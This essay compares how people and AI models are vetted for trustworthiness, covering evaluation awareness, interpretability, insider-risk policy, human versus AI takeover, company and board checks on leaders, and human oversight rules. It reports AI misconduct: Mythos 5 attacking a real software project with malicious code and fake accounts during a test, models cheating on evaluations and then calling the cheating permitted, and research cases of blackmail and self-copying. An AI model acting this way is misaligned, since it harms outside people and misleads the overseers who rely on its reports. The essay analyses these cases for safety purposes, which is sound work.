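A model that thinks everyone around it is simulated can behave worse, because it may see no harm in attacking them. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the model's internet access on, as it normally did at the time. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that the attack caused no real-world harm.

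In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise to find out why this happened. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model seems to think that nothing is real. Bad behaviour should likewise count against a person who says he thought the situation was a drill.

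Mythos 5's successors have behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or more awareness of being tested. The same doubt applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox tests, because Mythos 5.2's score would also improve if it had simply become better at spotting a deliberately weakened sandbox.

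Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, does not make AI testing worse than the vetting of people. Everyone who sits for a job interview or a polygraph knows that it is a test. Testers of AI models can still run some tests that the model does not recognize, though fewer than before, and interviewers have never been able to do this.

### Looking inside

No brain scan can reliably show whether a candidate is lying. AI developers have two partial substitutes. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can check that text for signs of trouble. Researchers can also use interpretability, which means studying the numbers inside a model to work out what it is representing. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 came from interpretability, and nobody could produce a similar figure for a job applicant's private suspicions.

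Neither method is dependable enough to settle whether a model can be trusted. Carlsmith notes that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect what drives its behaviour. AISI's pre-release testing suggests that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Interpretability might one day allow a thorough search for bad motives, but Carlsmith thinks it is very far from that now. He also sees a more basic limit, because a system that is much more capable than humans might think in concepts that humans cannot follow.

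Asking a model what it did works about as badly as research on human liars would suggest. AISI found that models sometimes cheat in tests of their hacking skills. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. When researchers asked models about their cheating, the models said it was wrong less than half the time and often described it as permitted, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

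### Changing what it wants

An employer who likes everything about a candidate except her attitude to bribes can reject her or watch her closely, but can't train a new attitude into her. AI developers can keep training a model until it behaves differently, though the change may apply only to situations like those in the training.

Carlsmith thinks good behaviour in current models extends fairly well, though not perfectly, to situations at least somewhat unlike those in their training. He also thinks that if developers can recognise good behaviour in a particular situation, they can probably train a model to produce it there. Recognising it may be harder than training it, and a developer who fails to notice a lie may reward it and so teach the model to lie.

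Training can also fail to carry over to new situations. People still get models to misbehave with specially worded requests, known as jailbreaks, even when developers can easily recognise the misbehaviour. Carlsmith warns that training away bad behaviour in one situation could keep producing it in another. People can be inconsistent too, like the schoolchildren who were honest in one setting and cheated in another. But with AI, researchers can compare training methods, discard the ones that fail and try again with the same starting model.

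They could also try to give an AI motives more like those of kind people. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* explores this idea, but says that nobody yet knows how to write code that would produce good social motives.

Developers have one advantage because they can stop training a model, which keeps its internal settings from changing the way a mayor's character may over ten years in office. This should reduce the risk that power will corrupt the model, but not remove it, because a model with fixed settings can still behave differently after reading thousands of pages of flattery. The advantage also disappears if the model keeps learning on the job.

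### One model in many posts

AISI ran its hacking exercise 43 times, and in nine of those runs (about 21%) Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Copies of one model do not all do the same thing in the same situation, partly because their words are generated with some randomness. So it is not inevitable that every copy would join a coup at once.

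But all the copies share the same inclination. If 20 copies each independently had a 21% chance of misbehaving, there would be a 99% chance that at least one did. A government that hired 20 people would also make mistakes, but those people would have different weaknesses, and some might report the others. Copies that all find the same bad argument convincing are less likely to catch each other.

A fault shared by every copy of an AI model is easier to repair than faults in separate people. If Anthropic finds a fault in a model, it can withdraw every copy, or retrain the model and replace every copy. When the FBI caught Robert Hanssen, it learned something about how to find the next spy, but it could not correct the motives of its other agents. This advantage depends on people discovering the fault while they can still act on it.

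### Treating models as insiders

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that the US government should manage AI models the way it manages people who could betray it. The paper comes mostly from staff at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Official definitions of insider risk usually include harm that the insider did not intend. AI models now run on classified military networks, and the Pentagon's AI platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have shown early forms of much of the misconduct that insider programmes exist to stop, including secretly reporting information to outsiders, attempting blackmail, sabotaging work and trying to copy themselves elsewhere.

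Existing rules mostly define an insider as a person or as personnel, so they may not apply to AI models. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and add controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring fail. They also want a list of behaviours that would make a model lose its access, much like the guidelines for security clearances. The government would keep checking a model's reliability, as it does for people under continuous vetting, instead of judging it only once, when it buys the model.

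These are sensible proposals, but the memorandum goes too far when it calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. Most of what a clearance investigator looks for, such as gambling debts or a divorce, has no equivalent in a model. Clearance holders also fear prison, and nobody has shown that the threat of losing access would deter a model in the same way. However, an agency can record everything a model does at work, which no employee would accept.

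Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may misbehave in a test designed to make it do so without misbehaving at work. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, for instance, it found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. But it found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to say things it knew to be false when instructed to.

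### Do safe motives have to be human?

Some researchers think the lack of a human mind is enough to make advanced AI unsafe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods give AI strange, inhuman drives that happen to cause good behaviour during training. They say a far more capable system would pursue those drives in ways its developers never saw, and that humanity would not survive.

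Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic, replied in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He accepts that AI motives may be quite alien, and that if a system relentlessly reshaped the world to fit slightly wrong long-term goals, the result could be worthless to people. But he thinks this argument applies to an AI that somebody wants to make ruler of the universe, and that developers can aim for something easier, a system that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power.

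His example is a model that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some odd cases. The model can still be safe if those cases never come up in its work, or if the difference does no great harm when they do. Similarly, two honest friends may disagree about whether a surprise party involves lying and still both be safe to trust with the accounts. A bank needs a cashier to leave the money alone, whether or not she shares its view of what would make the world better.

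This makes the task easier, but problems remain. A model with a long-term goal and a rule against lying may find a way to seize power without telling a lie, because a list of forbidden acts always has gaps. If the rule is too weak, the model will break it when the prize is large enough, like the leader who refused 50 points and accepted 150, but making the rule too strong may leave the model too cautious to be useful. Strange motives also make it harder to predict what a model will do in a new situation, which is the prediction that matters most. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems that are smarter than people and have alien drives, though he is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares that it would fail.

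### People in unfamiliar conditions

The worry that motives may not carry over to new situations applies to people too. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who devised an early form of digital cash, made this argument in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). Machine learning systems often go wrong on inputs unlike those in their training. Dai saw no reason to think human values are different, since they also formed under a limited range of conditions.

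He worried about what even a well-aligned AI could do to the people it served. It could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up, and their values might then yield more or less random answers. It could offer them pleasures as hard to resist as a video game far more addictive than existing ones. It could also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments, perhaps while sincerely trying to help.

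Dai's argument differs from the claim that power corrupts, because the ruler he describes may care about other people as much as ever. The problem is that she would face moral questions that no one has had to answer, such as whether to let people edit their children's loyalties or how many digital minds to create. Her record before taking office would contain nothing relevant to them. Dai gave a reason for concern but did not measure how often human values fail in this way. If he is right, choosing a good person leaves part of the alignment problem unsolved, and nobody can test her reactions thousands of times beforehand.

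### Would a human takeover be worse?

When comparing two risks, it also matters how bad each failure would be. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, first published in January 2025, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought compares two scenarios. In one, a person or small group uses AI to take control of the world. In the other, an AI system takes control for itself.

Davidson thinks AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty, and people still often benefit from them when nobody is looking. Developers mostly reward AI models for being helpful, honest and kind, and they can monitor a model far more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson also considers an AI less likely than a person to be sadistic or vengeful.

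The fair comparison is between the people and the AI systems that would take over the world, rather than between a random person and a random AI. Both groups are probably worse than average. Davidson draws this as a graph, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose people's values average 0 on a moral scale where higher is better, with a standard deviation of 1. AI values average 1, but we are much less sure what they will be, so their standard deviation is 3. Suppose also that any person or AI scoring below −2 takes over.

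For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average score of those below a cut-off *t* is

μ − σφ(*a*)/Φ(*a*), where *a* = (*t* − μ)/σ.

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at *a*, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of *a*. For people, *a* is −2 and the average among those who take over is about −2.4. For AI systems, *a* is −1 and the corresponding average is about −3.6. Although the AI is better on average across all cases, it is worse than a person if it takes over. It is also more likely to take over, with a chance of about 16% compared with 2.3% for a person.

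The result depends heavily on how much AI values vary. If they had the same standard deviation as human values, the average AI that took over would score about −2.3, slightly better than the average person who did. The two averages are equal when the standard deviation of AI values is about 1.2.

Davidson then qualifies the argument by arguing that whether someone seizes power depends mainly on their respect for limits, such as laws and other people's freedom, and only partly on how good their long-term aims are. A person with good plans for humanity might still seize power to carry them out. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to teach the system to respect limits, but only moderate evidence that its other values were bad.

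We can add this to the example by letting a low score for respect for limits cause the takeover, with the chances still 16% and 2.3%. If respect for limits and good values have a correlation of ρ, the average score for good values after a takeover is μ − ρσφ(*a*)/Φ(*a*).

| Correlation between respect for limits and good values | Average person who takes over | Average AI that takes over |
| --- | --- | --- |
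| 1 | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| 0.7 | −1.7 | −2.2 |
| 0.45 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Below a correlation of about 0.45, the AI takeover is less bad than the human one. The correlation may also differ between people and AI systems. Davidson expects a person who seized the world to be self-obsessed and manipulative, which suggests a high correlation for people. If it were 0.7 for people and 0.3 for AI systems, the human takeover would be clearly worse. Davidson leans towards that conclusion, but nobody has measured any of these quantities.

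### Replies to Davidson

The most important objection came from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. He thought Davidson was right if alignment turns out to be easy and wrong if it's hard. The difficulty of alignment affects both the chance that an AI takes over and how bad its values would be if it did. Hubinger expected developers to rely more on training that rewards a model for getting results, which he thought would make alignment much harder.

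Davidson himself had raised a similar concern, that a model trained mostly on automated tasks may acquire a drive to finish the job and care much less about anyone affected. The AISI incident fits that description, since Mythos 5 attacked a real project to complete an exercise.

Another commenter objected to Davidson's claim that AI systems will care about things people can recognise. In experiments, systems trained by reward have often learned goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended. An AI with unpredictable goals might wipe out humanity while pursuing them, whereas almost no competent person wants human extinction.

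The reply was that no person has ever had enough power to test that. Past conquerors had practical reasons to keep many people alive because they needed soldiers, farmers and officials, but a ruler who could replace them all with machines would have no such reasons. The first commenter answered that most of what people want, whether love or fear, comes from other people, and added that a terrible human regime might eventually change, while extinction is permanent. That last point seems the strongest argument for preferring the human takeover, and Davidson's moral scale leaves it out unless extinction gets an extremely low score.

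Several people also doubted that good behaviour by current models reveals much about their values. A model that acts kindly because of its training and instructions might stop if it had absolute power. Davidson replied that he expected Claude to stay nice even if it knew it had complete power over someone. Neither side could test this safely, for the same reasons nobody can test it on a person.

The argument over whether a human or an AI takeover would be worse matters less than it may seem when deciding whom to trust. Even the less harmful kind would do so much damage that the acceptable risk of it is close to zero.

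### Leaving decisions to AI

One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* suggested that a more powerful future AI model could serve as one branch of a world government for a fixed term, after which people could choose a different model or end the arrangement. But a fixed term limits an AI's power only if people can still remove it when the term ends.

Carlsmith doubts that it would be ideal to hand control of the world to an AI, even a perfectly benevolent one. He would rather people got safe help from very capable AI systems, including help deciding how much power to give AI later.

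Leaving a single task to an AI is much easier to justify than letting it govern. In driving, for example, a clean record is some evidence of safety because a company can count crashes over millions of similar journeys. One failure also harms a limited number of people, and a regulator can take the cars off the road. None of this is true of governing a country without checks, whether the ruler is a person or an AI. Many decisions fall between these two cases, however, and some that look like separate tasks, such as choosing which benefit claims to investigate, together make up a large part of governing.

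Keeping humans in charge would avoid giving unchecked power to an AI, but it would leave open which humans should be in charge and how anyone could be sure of their motives.

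## How are the people who control frontier AI checked now?

Most of the checks that AI companies use, or that experts have proposed, are meant to catch employees who might steal secrets for a foreign government. Few apply to the executives, directors and officials who decide what the most capable models do.

### Who could misuse a frontier model

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. An engineer who can copy them could sell them, and the buyer could then run the model without the company's safeguards. An engineer who can change the training could try to give the model a hidden loyalty. A chief executive may be able to order an engineer to do either, or keep an unrestricted version for private use. Directors can usually dismiss the chief executive, and a government can overrule the company.

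According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

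### How companies vet their staff

A week before that order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies to protect the companies' technology. These partnerships might include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum does not specify whom the companies should vet or what should disqualify someone.

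AI companies have been hiring people who used to catch spies for the government. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic says it vets staff strictly, and it has warned investors that people using false identities apply for its jobs and that foreign states may pressure employees after they join. OpenAI had already tightened its vetting by mid-2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Little is public about what this vetting involves or how many people fail it.

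Just Security's article proposes matching the checks to the harm an employee could do.

| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous weapons or hacking skills | Review of travel, business ties and continuing contacts abroad |
| Move model weights or disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, guidelines adapted from those for security clearances, and continuous vetting |

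This is a sensible way to spend a limited vetting budget. It judges people by their contacts and conduct instead of their passports, which matters because about 70% of the leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. But foreign contacts will be common among them, so the review, like polygraph screening, will have trouble picking out rare spies. If 1,000 of a company's employees have regular contacts abroad and one of them will steal secrets for a foreign state, the review will also cast suspicion on 999 innocent people.

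Deeper checks are harder under the law in California, where most of the leading companies have their headquarters. An employer there that buys a background report from an outside investigator must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and offer a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for certain jobs.

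Either solution would have a drawback. Unlike someone denied a clearance, an AI researcher who lost a job because of a secret recommendation might have no right to the reasons or a hearing. If the investigators had confused her with someone else, she might never find out.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, sets out how much protection a company would need against attackers of different strengths. It extends an earlier RAND scheme for protecting model weights to the techniques and know-how that make models better. These secrets are harder to guard than weights because they are in people's heads, and some can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

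RAND describes five levels of security for AI companies. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good ordinary security. Level 3 adds formal classification of secrets and a programme for detecting insider threats, and RAND thinks leading companies could probably start on it now. Levels 4 and 5, which are meant to defend against the most capable states, include vetting to government standards, isolated buildings, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies might need government help and years of preparation to reach them.

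Vetting is only a small part of this scheme, which relies mainly on compartmentalisation, or dividing up secrets so that few people know all of them. This limits what a spy can take, even one no investigator would have caught. It also slows research, because scientists who cannot discuss their work with each other will repeat mistakes and miss ideas.

### The recording device at OpenAI

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. On 9 October, federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers on suspicion of installing it. He had worked there since July 2025 and had no authority to use the room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

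Prosecutors say cameras filmed a former OpenAI worker accused of bugging a conference room as he entered it and checked behind the television. They also say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reported in October that prosecutors had not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

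He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted. His lawyer had earlier called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). Prosecutors treated his family's one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia as a sign that he meant to flee. The defence replied that he had bought them more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, so that the family could spend his paternity leave there. A judge ordered him held until trial because of concern about his Saudi ties, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026).

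Some former employees were not surprised that someone had planted a device. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The code's sprawl may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI says that it keeps its most sensitive work, including model weights, elsewhere under strict controls, and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. One of the sources said that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, before the device was found.

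### What vetting could have shown

A background check in July 2025 would have found a man who had studied at MIT and Berkeley, worked in technology for about a decade, and lived in the United States for most of his adult life. He was a permanent resident on his way to becoming a citizen. A more thorough check might have found his bank accounts in Saudi Arabia. It might also have found his contact with the royal, since prosecutors say the two exchanged messages throughout 2025 and 2026. But a private employer has no right to read an applicant's WhatsApp messages.

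None of this would have shown that he planned to bug a room. Researchers from many countries get job offers from home, and most of those who consider them are not spies. If he is guilty, he may have formed the plan only after OpenAI hired him, like the many Americans who began spying years after receiving security clearances. If he is innocent, a check that kept him out would have produced a false positive.

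His behaviour at work may have offered better evidence. A court filing alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Monitoring for unusual searches could have alerted someone, though it would also flag an employee helping to plan such a trip. A better lock on the conference room would have helped whatever his motives were. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quotes researchers who likewise called for tighter controls on what employees can access.

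### Why these checks stop short of the top

Checking someone for foreign ties is very different from checking whether they are fit to hold power. Investigators looking for spies want to know whether a person is working for someone else. A chief executive with no debts or foreign ties could pass the strictest test in Just Security's proposal and still want to use a powerful model to rig an election and take power for himself.

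Some checks apply to senior leaders. American companies with classified contracts must normally get their most senior manager cleared, and publicly listed companies must disclose their directors' and executives' recent bankruptcies and criminal convictions. But a clearance is a judgement about whether someone will keep secrets, and a clean record is weak evidence of how a person would use a system that could do the work of thousands of officials.

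AI industry leaders have agreed to more checks on their models than on themselves. On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on how models behave, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of directors to oversee the rest. An independent committee might notice an executive trying to get around the controls. But the accord creates no legal requirements, and none of its layers involves examining the character or aims of the people in charge.

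Boards are responsible for checking the people who control frontier AI, but some boards cannot do it. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its directors could not keep him out of power for long if he objected. OpenAI's board looked much stronger in 2023.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI was a company controlled by a charity whose purpose was to make sure that advanced AI benefited humanity. The charity's board could dismiss the chief executive without a vote from outside investors, including Microsoft. On 17 November, four of the board's six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Within five days they had agreed to take him back, and most of the four were leaving the board.

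Helen Toner, one of the four, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years and had sometimes lied to the board. For example, she said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that he had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection. He had earlier apologised for how he dealt with a director he thought was harming the company, saying he should have handled it with more grace.

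OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Sam Altman's dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, they attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. The new directors expressed confidence in him and returned him to the board. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't judge how well the evidence supported these conclusions.

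More evidence came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. Musk claimed that Altman and others had enriched themselves by abandoning the charity's mission (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman, testified in 2025 that before the vote he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the memo's material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

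*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) describes Murati's own evidence, given under oath in 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Her testimony is more specific than the board's public statement and comes from someone who worked closely with Altman, but she now runs a rival company. Sutskever also relied heavily on her, so the two senior colleagues' complaints were less independent than they might have seemed to the directors.

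A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict concerned Musk's legal claims, so it did not settle whether the directors had judged Altman correctly.

### Judging a leader and removing one

The directors had watched Altman for years and had heard from people who reported to him, which gave them better evidence than any test or interview could have. But it was evidence about his conduct, and their description of him as "not consistently candid" fits several motives. Someone may withhold information from a board because he wants power, because he thinks its members will obstruct a good cause, or because he is busy and careless.

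The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but not enough practical power to keep him out. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. Sutskever and Murati signed it, although their complaints had helped persuade the board to remove him. Many employees admired Altman, and many had money at stake in a pending share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board had also told employees almost nothing about its reasons. A fuller explanation might have won some of them over, though it could have exposed the people who had complained.

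Altman's return to OpenAI is poor evidence that the board was wrong about him, because the outcome depended on who could do the most damage to the company by leaving. The staff and Microsoft may have corrected the board's mistake or overridden a justified check on a powerful man.

Better vetting has limited value if a board is unlikely to make a dismissal last. If a board has an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous leader and a 25% chance of making a dismissal last, it will stop 20% of dangerous leaders. Raising its chance of recognising them to 95% would increase that to only about 24%, whereas doubling its chance of making a dismissal last would increase it to 40%.

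OpenAI's staff were a stronger check on its leadership than its board was. They used their power to protect the chief executive, but staff could also use it against a chief executive in the future. This check will weaken as AI does more of the work at AI companies, because a threat to resign matters less when the leader doesn't need the people making it.

NSPM-11 weakens a different check, the ability of companies to stop officials from misusing their models. It requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. There is a good reason for this, since soldiers in battle should not depend on a supplier's goodwill. But a company convinced that an official was using its model to commit a crime would have one less way to respond. The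 memorandum instead makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. These officials answer to the president, who does not need a security clearance.

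## What does this mean for human oversight of AI?

Governments and AI companies often answer fears about powerful AI by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can stop, what the system does. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this as fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government. The public must then trust the overseer instead of the AI. Overseers protect the public only if they can judge what the system is doing, pay attention, and want to prevent harm. Most of the rules and research concern overseers' ability and attention, and much less concerns their motives.

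### Overseers who can't keep up

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when it is wrong. People also reject good advice from software after seeing it err once.

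Overload makes both mistakes more likely. Overseers have many cases to review on "a tight schedule", according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Someone with 400 cases to check in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Overseers may also lose skill, because people stay skilled through practice and the AI now does the work that gave them that practice, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out. An overseer who has approved routine decisions for years could be least skilled when the system fails.

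Green thinks oversight rules can do harm by creating a false sense of security that makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms. He would require agencies to provide evidence that their overseers can do the job before using an algorithm.

The European Union's AI Act requires institutions that use high-risk AI to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as *Judges-in-the-loop?* explains. Article 14, the main provision on oversight, also mentions automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of trying to remove a bias by law. Knowing about a bias may not cure it, and some researchers doubt that extra training helps much.

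### Overseers who misuse their position

Better training and more authority don't correct an overseer's bad aims, and may make him more dangerous. Suppose an official oversees an AI system that picks tax returns for investigation. A tired official will approve whatever list it produces, but one who wants to hurt the opposition can add its donors, remove his friends, and blame the algorithm for both. His training helps him choose changes that will look normal, and he makes them with the override authority that the AI Act requires him to have.

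An official who oversees an AI system could also do harm by stopping it when it is working properly. For example, he could switch off a fraud detector when it flags his own payments.

The AI Act requires four things of an overseer, and none of them concerns motive. Agencies could vet overseers as they vet people for security clearances, but vetting works poorly on someone who has done nothing wrong yet. If vetting still leaves a 1% chance that an overseer would abuse the position, structural safeguards have to protect against that remaining risk.

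Those safeguards have to come before any action that can't be reversed. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, distinguishes first-degree oversight, by people who influence a decision before it takes effect, from second-degree oversight, by people who review it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal boards. An appeal board can cancel an unfair tax bill and expose the official behind it, but no later review can undo a missile strike.

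### Two people for every warhead

The US armed forces already have a rule for irreversible actions, the two-person concept, which they apply to nearly everyone who handles a nuclear weapon. It is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", according to *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013).

Under the Air Force rule, both members of a team must hold a certificate from the Personnel Reliability Program, know the safety requirements of the task, and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. A person alone in a restricted zone violates the rule if he has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if he never touches it, so nobody has to work out what he intended. In missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time, according to the President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. The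 Air Force rule allows an exception when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or the security of a weapon, but war exercises don't count as emergencies.

In 2020 the US Air Force moved the two-person rule into a broader set of instructions, the *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program*. These require measures to prevent anyone from deliberately launching a weapon except under emergency war orders or when "directed by competent authority".

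Those orders come from one person, the president, who "does not need the concurrence" of military advisers or Congress to order a launch, according to the Congressional Research Service, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The advisers can give an opinion but must then transmit the order and carry it out, according to the research service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Its *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that, by some estimates, about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space support the president's authority over these weapons.

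The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began partly as a safeguard, since it took the decision to use them away from unelected generals. In August 1945, after destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki, American forces planned to drop a third atomic bomb. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) recounts that President Truman told them not to use another without his explicit approval. The National Security Council made the president's authority formal policy in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*.

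The law could require a second approval for a first strike but not for retaliation. A president who wants to strike first usually has time to ask someone else. If enemy missiles are minutes away, however, a second approver who is ill, unreachable or disloyal could prevent any response, and an enemy who knew this might be more willing to attack.

For now, the two-person rule prevents officers from using a weapon without the president's order. If the president orders its use without good reason, there is almost no formal check, only the chance that the people who receive the order will refuse it.

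### What a second approver adds

Suppose that after vetting, each approver still has a 1% chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to approve a harmful action. If two approvers must agree and their chances of being corrupt are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.01%, a hundredth of the risk with one approver.

But two approvers often have something in common. The same minister may have appointed them, or the same foreign government may have bribed them. Let *s* be the chance that a common cause corrupts everyone, and *r* the chance that any one approver is corrupt without it. The chance that all *n* approvers are corrupt is

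*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*ⁿ.

If a tenth of each approver's 1% risk is shared, *s* is 0.1% and *r* is about 0.9%. Two approvers then both fail in about 0.11% of cases, eleven times as often as if their risks were independent. The table also shows how often good decisions are wrongly blocked as approvers are added, assuming that each approver wrongly blocks 5% of them and that these mistakes are independent.

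| Approvers who must all agree | All corrupt, independent risks | All corrupt, a tenth of the risk shared | At least one blocks a good decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.10% | 22.6% |

When approvers share a risk of corruption, going from two to five barely lowers the chance that all of them are corrupt, and adding more can never bring it below 0.1%. The extra three people mainly block more good decisions. It would be better to choose two approvers with less in common. Halving the shared part of the risk would lower the chance that both are corrupt to about 0.06%.

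Inattention can cancel the benefit of a two-person rule. Suppose either of two independent officials can propose an action that the other must approve, and that honest officials approve half of all requests without reading them. The chance that a corrupt official gets a harmful action through is back to 1%, the same as if one official acted alone, because there are now two people who might be corrupt and a corrupt official's request is approved unread half the time. The rule therefore needs overseers with enough time to read requests, and Green's complaints about overload fully apply to it.

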